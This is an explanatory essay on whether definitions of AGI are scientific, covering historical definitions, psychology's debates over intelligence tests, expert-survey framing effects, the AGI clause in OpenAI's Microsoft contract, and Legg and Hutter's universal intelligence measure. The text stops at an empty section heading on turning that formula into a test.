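# Are definitions of AGI scientific? The criticism that experts assert them without evidence

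## What it means to assert a definition of AGI rather than test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with abilities roughly as broad as a human's, unlike a program that can only play chess or only read X-rays. Beyond that rough idea, companies, laboratories and groups of well-known researchers have each published different definitions, and a system can meet one but not another. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that its new model Astra might be AGI or close to it. George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, and that by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

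A recurring criticism is that experts simply assert these definitions. Someone decides that AGI means matching a well-educated adult, or doing most paid work, or picking up new skills quickly. Somebody then holds a system up against the definition and reports the outcome as a discovery about the system, when a good part of it follows from what the drafters wrote down. The criticism bundles four charges together:

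- No evidence supports what the definition includes.
- Its weights and thresholds are arbitrary.
- No finding could show it to be wrong.
- Its authors have a stake in the verdict.

Whether a definition can be tested doesn't depend on whether its author stands to gain from it. A company with billions at stake can write one that outsiders can test, while a professor with nothing to gain can choose a threshold arbitrarily.

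If a definition's drafters list ten abilities, a critic can ask why they chose ten, and why they included memory but not humour. A critic can also question the threshold. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who gave the field its name, told Musser; he sees no reason to think that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. A drafter who chooses the human level still has to say which human, since beating the median worker is very different from beating the best one.

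Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that most definitions of AGI read like descriptions but are really decisions about how to use a word, and that they leave several parameters unstated. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. Anyone free to choose these after a test can reconcile almost any result with the verdict they prefer, so almost nothing could count against the definition. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), AGI has more definitions than any other concept in the field, but disappointingly few of them specify anything measurable.

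*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, so features of a company's own best model get mixed into its definition. Some critics quoted by Science News in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) go further and treat AGI as little more than a marketing term. Aguilera Briones takes a more careful position, which seems right, that a criterion is not false just because it comes from a party that profits from the verdict, but it is suspect as a public standard, much as a safety standard would be if the regulated firm had written it.

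### Where the term came from

Nobody designed the term AGI for the importance it now has. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, traces it to Mark Gubrud. In 1997 he used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it for a book that Goertzel was preparing, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published under that title in 2007. Legg is a co-author of the 2026 paper, so its account of his part in the history is close to first-hand.

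The book's definition requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. It does not require human-level ability. Gubrud's definition requires the brain's speed and complexity and does not mention self-understanding. Neither definition came with a test, and a machine could meet either one without meeting the other.

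Asserting a definition of AGI without testing it did little harm at first. Musser describes the early AGI researchers as an iconoclastic community that held on to the goal of thinking machines through the lean 1990s, when, Goertzel recalls, talking about it made people think you were a "nutcase". The term named a shared goal, which didn't require a cut-off score. The lack of a test becomes a problem when investors, regulators and the parties to a contract want to know whether AGI has been achieved.

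### Choosing a scale and testing a measure

A stipulative definition is a decision about how to use a word. If a legislature defines an adult, for voting purposes, as anyone aged eighteen or over, nobody can refute the definition. Critics can argue that seventeen would have been wiser, but that is an argument about what the definition should achieve. If a definition of AGI is purely stipulative, critics are right that no finding could show it to be wrong, but this is true of any stipulative definition.

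An operational definition identifies a concept with a procedure for measuring it. For example, temperature could be defined as whatever a mercury thermometer reads. People who disagree can then settle the matter by measuring, but a problem arises when there is a second instrument. Suppose a maker marks the level of mercury in a glass tube as 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, divides the space between evenly, and does the same with a sealed tube of alcohol. The two thermometers agree at both ends because the maker set them to, but they differ by several degrees in the middle. On a strict operational view, this difference needs no explanation, because two procedures define two concepts. Physicists instead assumed that both tubes measured one quantity imperfectly. They compared thermometers with different fillings, found that gases agreed with one another best, and eventually tied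 the scale to the laws of heat instead of to any particular substance. Nearly everything about the scale was open to testing except the choice of zero.

Depression is a closer comparison to intelligence, because no instrument measures it directly. It is a construct, an attribute that people infer from behaviour, including what patients say about themselves. One common questionnaire has nine questions, each scored 0 to 3, and a total of ten or more usually prompts further assessment. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading that total as a measure of depression. High scorers should be the people whom clinicians, interviewing them separately, also judge to be depressed. Scores should fall when treatment works, and should not track something else, such as a general readiness to complain. The cut-off at ten is a choice, and a lower one would catch more depressed people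 but also flag more healthy ones. Critics who call such a threshold arbitrary tend to overlook that it can be chosen and still have evidence behind it, because researchers can count and publish both kinds of error.

The same questionnaire has items about tiredness and poor appetite. A patient on chemotherapy may score high on both for reasons unrelated to mood, so a total of twelve may not mean the same thing on a cancer ward as in a family doctor's waiting room. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. For AGI the two populations are humans and machines, and we have no reason to assume invariance between them. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework borrows its categories from human psychology, think that some aspects of human cognition will probably be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that those systems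 will probably have processes that humans lack.

Factor analysis is the statistical method behind many lists of human abilities, including the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that one 2025 definition of AGI adopts. It starts from a table of correlations. In a decathlon, for example, fast sprinters tend to be good long jumpers, and people who put the shot far tend to throw the discus far. The method looks for a small number of underlying variables that would reproduce the whole table. Here it might find two, which the analyst has to name and would probably call speed and strength. The result also depends on who competed and which events were included. A decathlon has no swimming, so the analysis can't produce a swimming factor.

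The American journalist Walter Lippmann criticized the intelligence tests of his day with an example from sport. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) imagines a committee of sports experts asked to measure the "true athletic capacity" of all men in an hour. After much guessing and some experimenting, they settle on a short sprint, a jump or two, a throw at a bull's eye and a few other events. They try the test on champions and poor athletes, find that the champions do better on the whole, and declare the average score to be normal athletic ability. Lippmann grants that such a test might give some clue, but to show that it measured athletic ability, the committee would have to show that people who did well in the test also did well in athletics. A bell curve of scores would not show this, because counting heads from the same number of coin flips for each person would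 also produce a bell curve.

### Every definition is partly a choice

Defenders of a definition can reply that critics are demanding something no science has, a definition that involves no choices. People chose the foot and the pound as units, and they chose ten points as the cutoff on the depression questionnaire.

The reply is sound but incomplete, and Lippmann himself supplied half of it. In an article a week earlier, *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he called the standard foot and the standard pound "arbitrarily accepted" and saw no problem in that, because people had learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. He objected to intelligence tests because nobody had yet isolated intelligence in the same way. An arbitrary unit is harmless once it is clear that there is one thing to measure. The reply therefore answers the crude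 complaint that somebody picked the number, but not Lippmann's more serious objection.

A definition of AGI starts as a decision about what a word means, but the people who write or use it usually go on to claim that the listed abilities belong together, that a system which meets the threshold will be able to do most jobs, or that the world will change when one does. Those claims can be false, and at least some of them can be checked now. Researchers can test whether systems that do well on one part of the definition tend to do well on the others. If they don't, a single total hides more than it reveals. Researchers can also test whether the measure predicts anything outside itself, as Lippmann asked of the sprint and the punching machine, and whether two teams working separately with the same system and definition reach the same verdict.

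A definition that failed all three checks would be useless rather than false, and its authors would have a reason to change it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap also included usefulness among his requirements for an exact concept that replaces a loose one. The authors' stake in their definition is mainly a reason for somebody else to run the checks.

In a small exercise, Aguilera Briones took the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and assessed it under five families of definitions. The verdict changed with the definition, even though the systems and the evidence, from 2024 and 2025, stayed the same. Only the family that looks purely at task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic family gave no verdict without evidence that AI was actually replacing labour. One person selected the definitions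 and did all the scoring, so, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges, the exercise has not shown that different graders would agree. Aguilera Briones concludes that more evidence about capabilities will not settle the dispute by itself. Some critics go further and hold that any choice of what counts as intelligence expresses values, which no test could settle.

### Psychologists and the definition of intelligence

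Psychologists faced a similar problem in defining human intelligence. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists what they took intelligence to be, and fourteen gave their views. Lewis Terman, who had produced the best-known American intelligence test, thought it was the ability to think abstractly. Edward Thorndike described it as the power to give good responses from the standpoint of truth or fact, and Herbert Woodrow as a capacity to acquire capacity. Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen experts, who also disagreed. Metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking, was prominent in their answers but had hardly figured in 1921, presumably because psychologists' interests had changed rather than human intelligence itself. Surveying experts shows what they think is important, but a list of abilities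 based only on their opinions is open to the charge that its contents are asserted without evidence.

Intelligence testers did not wait for an agreed definition. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring began from their observations that people differ widely on a test, cannot raise their scores much by trying again, and rank in roughly the same order on a second test. From this he drew his well-known conclusion that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

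Out of context, Boring's sentence sounds like a rigid operational definition. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a modern review, defends him by saying that the sentence described what someone unfamiliar with the research would think, not his own opinion. His text does not fully support that defense, since he uses the definition for the rest of the article. But he does call it narrow, and he means it to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". The way to extend it was to study correlations between tests. Single tests, such as those of arithmetic or verbal relations, correlate with one another less well than whole batteries do. Boring's explanation was that each test draws partly on a common factor and partly on a special ability, and that the special abilities roughly cancel out in a battery.

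Boring also limited what could be inferred from a score. The army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, and he saw no paradox in this, because the tests measured one factor, which was distinct from a surgeon's knowledge and skill. He wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence", which has a much broader everyday meaning. He was equally careful about animals, writing that a maze or puzzle-box cannot count as a test of intelligence in his sense unless observed correlations establish the connection. This problem, later named measurement invariance, applies to language models at least as much as to animals.

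Boring based his statement that intelligence is what the tests test on stable scores from large numbers of people and a table of correlations between different tests. Defining AGI as what the AGI benchmarks test would require the same kind of evidence.

### How much hangs on the wording

If experts shared a clear concept of AGI, small changes in wording should not move their forecasts much. The best-known evidence that wording does move them is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). One group of 1,714 answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", reached when the same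 holds for every occupation. Both groups were asked to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

For each respondent the researchers fitted a curve of probability over time, and then they averaged the curves. The average for all tasks reaches 50% in 2047. For all occupations it gets there in 2116. (These are not the answers of a median respondent, though people often quote them that way.) The two earlier rounds of the survey had the same pattern:

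| Survey | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

This is odd, because an occupation is presumably either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupations are left. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the 69-year gap, but some of it may come from differences between the questions other than the switch from "tasks" to "occupations". They told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. They asked about occupations after asking about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after asking people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may well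 have made them think of the hardest cases.

The survey also compared two ways of asking about the same definition. Half the respondents named the years by which machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by certain fixed years. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Part of the instability therefore comes from the forecasting, and even a perfect definition would not remove it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

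Other surveys have worded the threshold differently. A 2019 survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set it at doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and took its tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations. In a 2025 exercise that the AI Futures Project describes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the threshold covered every cognitive task and the median answer was 2030. The participants were different, however, so the earlier date can't be attributed to the wording alone.

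In a more recent survey, run between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a specific definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, said 2047. Each number in the definition is a choice, and a footnote to the same announcement gives a different threshold: top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not directly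 when a system would meet the definition.

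## OpenAI's economic definition and the contract that relied on it

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter states the company's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and explains the term as meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify a measure, a threshold or a group of humans for comparison.

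The definition was probably good enough for a mission statement, although one promise in the Charter depends on it. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The specifics would be left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Estimating that chance requires knowing what counts as success, which two cooperating projects could presumably agree on. In 2019 the definition went into a contract with Microsoft, and the two companies had opposite interests in how to interpret it.

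### What the wording leaves open

"Highly autonomous" rules out ordinary machines. Most Americans in 1800 worked on farms, and a combine harvester now far outperforms them at harvesting wheat, but it usually has a driver. The term is less clear for software. OpenAI did not specify how long a system must run alone or how much checking it may need, so it is unclear whether a system qualifies if it works alone for a day and then needs a person to check the result.

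The Charter refers to "systems" in the plural, while the Microsoft contract refers to "a highly autonomous system". If the plural is taken literally, a translation program, a bookkeeping program and a few hundred other specialized programs might qualify together, although none of them would be general. The contract's singular wording would require one system to meet the definition by itself.

The Charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. Almost any working surgical robot would operate better than a randomly chosen adult, but it might still be worse than every surgeon in the country. The sensible comparison is probably with people who do the job for a living. The Charter also doesn't mention cost. A system that drafts slightly better contracts than a lawyer, at ten times the lawyer's fee, outperforms the lawyer on quality, but no client would hire it. Grace and colleagues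 and the Forecasting Research Institute included cost in their definitions.

"Economically valuable work" could mean only paid work, which would include a nanny's childcare but not the same care given by a parent. It could also include or exclude physical work. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. The Charter doesn't use the word "cognitive", and it requires AGI to outperform humans. Under the paraphrase, a system could qualify without being able to do physical work, and by only matching human performance.

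"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear half of what. Suppose a small town pays for only five kinds of work, and a new system outperforms the people who do three of them.

| Work | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Does the system outperform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 300 | $20 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | 60 | $25 | $1,500 | Yes |
| Translation | 40 | $25 | $1,000 | Yes |
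| Nursing | 150 | $50 | $7,500 | No |
| Surgery | 50 | $180 | $9,000 | No |

The system passes by tasks, with three out of five, and by hours, with 400 out of 600. It fails by wages, because those three tasks account for only $8,500 of the $25,000 the town pays each week, or 34%. Counting tasks is the weakest of these methods, since the count depends on how somebody drew up the list. If the town's clerk splits surgery into diagnosis, operation and aftercare, the same system wins at only three tasks out of seven and fails.

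Measuring by wages has a different problem, because the system itself affects them. Suppose it makes answering customers so cheap that the town's bill for that work drops from $6,000 to $600. The system is as capable as before, yet the work it does best now makes up about 16% of the town's spending instead of 34%. Money may keep moving towards whatever machines still do badly, so the work done by a series of very capable systems might never reach half of spending. Freezing the list of jobs and wages at a stated date would fix this, but somebody has to choose the date, and a list frozen in 1800 would be mostly farm work.

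Even so, an economic definition has an advantage over most of its rivals because it refers to facts people can observe. Statistical offices already collect data on hours and wages. People who disagree about whether a machine understands anything can still agree about whether it did the accounts correctly. OpenAI has never publicly filled the gaps in the Charter's wording, but each could be filled with a number or a named comparison group. It's hard to see how anyone would do that for the "self-understanding" in Goertzel and Pennachin's definition.

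### The clause in the Microsoft contract

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would raise some of it by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing infrastructure, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI in the Charter's words, changed only to the singular.

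*OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some Microsoft executives objected to the clause during the negotiations because they thought it was arbitrary and unenforceable. Its sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, also said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted the clause because the company was so far behind on AI. People on one side of the deal had therefore complained that this definition was arbitrary years before outside critics could read the contract.

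OpenAI let its own board decide when it had attained AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes the company's explanation that a system the board determined to be AGI would be "excluded from" intellectual property (IP) licenses "and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The organization that would escape its obligations by declaring AGI was therefore also the only one entitled to declare it. OpenAI could reply that this was a nonprofit board and that the Charter names humanity as the company's primary duty, ahead of any investor. According to Nolan, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use a high-performing model to declare AGI prematurely.

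### The reported threshold of $100 billion

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to profit. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the key passage, under which the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

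The report's phrase "only when" makes the $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. People often shorten the definition to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", and the standard objection is that a narrow product can earn as much. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, most of it from advertising, but on The Decoder's reading an advertising business that profitable would not have qualified.

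The more serious problem is that a general system could earn little. If three companies each built a machine that could do most jobs, competition might push prices down to the cost of electricity and chips, and none of them would make $100 billion. Profit depends on rivals, patents and costs as well as on what a machine can do. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Under the profit condition, AGI was therefore also some way off for reasons unrelated to the quality of OpenAI's models.

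The threshold makes sense as a contract term, because it would stop OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before its systems could generate enough profit to pay the early investors in full. But the figure comes from a cap on those investors' returns. If they had negotiated a cap twice as high, AGI would have required twice the profit. The test is also less objective than it looks. An accountant can check what a company has earned, but someone has to forecast whether its systems have "the ability to generate" a given sum.

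### What the expert panel could have used as evidence

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement. Once OpenAI declares AGI, OpenAI (2025) explained, an independent expert panel will verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, as would the exclusivity of its Azure cloud for OpenAI's programming interface.
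- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the share as roughly 20%.

The companies did not name the panel's members, quote a definition or say what evidence would be enough. Transformer noted at the time that the procedure and the definition remained unclear.

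The panel could have tested the Charter's wording fairly directly. It could have drawn tasks at random from the O\*NET database, weighted them by wages at a fixed date, and given them to the system and to people who do those jobs. Other professionals would then have graded the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The test would have been slow and expensive, though cheap compared with the sums at stake. It would also have covered only work that can be delivered as a file, so the panel would have had to decide whether the definition includes physical work such as plumbing.

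Records from firms that use the system would be closer to real work. They could show how long it runs without help, how often staff redo its output, and whether the firm still hires people for the same job. But a hospital may keep its surgeons for legal reasons however good the system is, and another firm may dismiss staff too early because its managers believe the advertising. OpenAI and Microsoft would also hold much of the data. National employment statistics don't come from either company, but they are published late, and job losses caused by a recession can look a lot like job losses caused by automation.

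Before the panel could use any of this evidence to decide the matter, it would have needed to know which humans and which work the definition covered, and what share of that work was enough. If the contract didn't specify these, the panel would have been writing the definition while appearing to apply it. Courts routinely interpret phrases like "reasonable care", but they have centuries of earlier cases to guide them, and the panel would have had none. In *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, said the arrangement "seemed like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

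The panel could reject a premature declaration of AGI, which was Microsoft's worry, but under the announced terms it would have nothing to verify if OpenAI made no declaration. The same agreement used thresholds in computing power to limit the models that Microsoft could build with OpenAI's intellectual property before any declaration of AGI. The companies didn't publish the figures, but engineers can measure computing power, so the companies were apparently able to agree on a condition that could be checked.

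### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure readers that their own arrangement stood. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not quote the definition, so an outsider couldn't tell whether it still included the reported profit condition.

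Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, but with a cap on the total. OpenAI (2026) described these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The term AGI does not appear in the announcement.

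The claim that the AGI clause is gone is therefore an inference, which several observers drew within a day or so. Willison hedged it with "as far as I can tell". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the "until AGI" condition had gone, and Heath concluded that declaring AGI no longer meant anything. They are almost certainly right about the revenue share and the exclusive licence, because the payments now run to a fixed date and the licence is no longer exclusive. The clause's status is less certain for the research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights to them could end with the panel's verdict, and the April announcement does not cover them, so it is unclear whether the panel still has a role. Whatever OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his colleagues said about AGI when Astra came out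 later that year would not change the payments to Microsoft.

### The four charges

OpenAI offered no evidence for its definition, saying only that the Charter reflected a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside the company. A purely stipulative definition needs no evidence, but the contract also assumed that a system just past the halfway mark in paid work differs enough from one just below it to justify different commercial terms. That claim does need evidence, and nobody seems to have argued for it in public.

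The charge of arbitrariness holds for both versions, for different reasons. The Charter gives no unit for measuring "most", and the $100 billion threshold measures profit, which is even further from general intelligence than the Charter's wording. The switch to profit did make the definition easier to test. The Charter's wording can't fail a test until somebody fills in the gaps, whereas the profit condition comes much closer to something an outsider could check. Even Hanna and Bender (2025), who regard AGI as a vague term that helps technology companies avoid accountability, call the profit figure a "much more well-defined metric" in *The Myth of AGI*.

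Hanna and Bender also argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The Charter is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI published its definition a year before the Microsoft deal and can hardly have written it as a way out of that deal. The later history is much better evidence, because between 2019 and 2026 the companies changed who would judge whether AGI had been reached and what would follow from that judgment, and they cited no finding about what AI systems could do in any of the published announcements. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest over that judgment, but an independent body would have had to certify the definition too.

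Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the agreement that gave a panel the power to verify whether it had been reached. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* reports that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now prefer the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They plan to "define what that means" when they get there, so they could choose the threshold after seeing the system.

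## Two definitions derived from theory: Legg and Hutter's, and Chollet's

OpenAI never explained in public how it arrived at "most economically valuable work". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in 2007, and François Chollet, in 2019, argued at length for each part of their definitions, drawing largely on the theory of computation and learning. They defined intelligence rather than AGI, so neither definition sets a score at which a machine becomes generally intelligent. Both definitions have since led to awkward results, some of them found by the people who wrote the definitions.

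### One sentence from seventy definitions

Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of learning, began by collecting existing definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71, including one of their own. Of these, 18 come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

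The contents therefore have some evidence behind them, but it is evidence about opinion, with the same weakness as the surveys of psychologists in 1921 and 1986. Legg and Hutter also relied on judgment to distill the definitions. For the main argument of *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they picked ten definitions that in their view shared a perspective, then argued that most of the others were compatible with it. The fit is sometimes loose. The psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote that intelligence is a composite of several functions, not a single ability, and that it consists of whatever people need to survive and advance in a particular culture. Legg and Hutter answer that culture is part of the environment, but they still give every agent a single number, which Anastasi would presumably have resisted. They concede that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively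 correct.

### The formula

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter used the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. At each turn, an agent sends an action to its environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Rewards can also give a goal to an agent that understands no language, much as treats do with a dog.

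The agent's "universal intelligence" is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
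- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
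- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with each extra bit of program needed to describe the environment, so an environment that takes ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights of some kind, because E contains infinitely many environments. The score still favours breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it does nothing useful outside chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

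It is less obvious why simple environments should count the most. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter infer that using the razor is part of being intelligent, and that a measure should on average reward agents for using it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their effort to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number series looks like weak evidence for giving simple environments more weight. It shows that people who write intelligence tests prefer simple patterns, but someone could accept that and still think performance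 in a complicated environment, such as a hospital ward, should count for more than performance in a coin game.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

K depends on the reference machine. A programming language with a built-in command for circles needs a shorter program to draw one than a language that only has straight lines. The choice of machine can therefore change which of two agents scores as more intelligent.

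Suppose only two environments existed, both loosely based on toy examples from Legg and Hutter's paper. In Switch, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. In Slide, it earns a small reward for sitting at the bottom of a playground slide, nothing for climbing up, and a large reward for sliding down. One agent, Rememberer, remembers its last action but never plans ahead. Its expected total reward is 0.8 in Switch and 0.4 in Slide. Another agent, Planner, plans two steps ahead but forgets its last action. Its expected total reward is 0.4 in Switch and 0.8 in Slide. Machine A needs 2 bits to describe Switch and 4 to describe Slide, while Machine B needs 4 bits for Switch and 2 for Slide.

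| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Switch | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Weight of Slide | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Rememberer's score | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| Planner's score | 0.150 | 0.225 |

Rememberer is more intelligent than Planner with machine A as the reference machine and less intelligent with machine B, although neither agent has changed. The choice of reference machine is therefore not harmless in the way that the choice of a standard foot is. Lippmann was right that the standard foot was arbitrary but harmless, since converting feet to metres never changes which of two people is taller.

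A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change K. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But K is an exponent in an environment's weight, so a translator of 20 bits could change that weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

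Eight years later Hutter helped to show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure. They described an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", with zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to "heaven", with full reward forever. They proved that some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, some machine gives it nearly the maximum score, even if the agent does nothing. In their abstract they call the measure "entirely subjective".

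Leike and Hutter proved that if two agents earn different rewards in some environment, each outperforms the other in at least one environment. So no agent does as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, which would be a ranking that holds on every machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they don't know of a satisfactory definition of a natural one that would rule such rigged machines out. Markus Müller tried to find one by studying how easily universal machines can simulate each other, and proved that the distribution he needed does not exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. Leike and Hutter also mention a partial remedy from Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which is to choose symmetric weights so that an agent acting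 at random scores exactly one half. Every environment then has the same weight as its copy with the rewards reversed, so the two cancel out and the heaven-and-hell trick fails. Symmetry would not settle whether Rememberer or Planner is more intelligent, though, because it doesn't fix the weight of Switch relative to Slide.

Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), restates the definition to include the weights explicitly, so that a score is always relative to a stated choice of weights. This seems the right way to read the formula, which gives a precise result only after a person has decided which environments matter.

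### Turning the formula into a test

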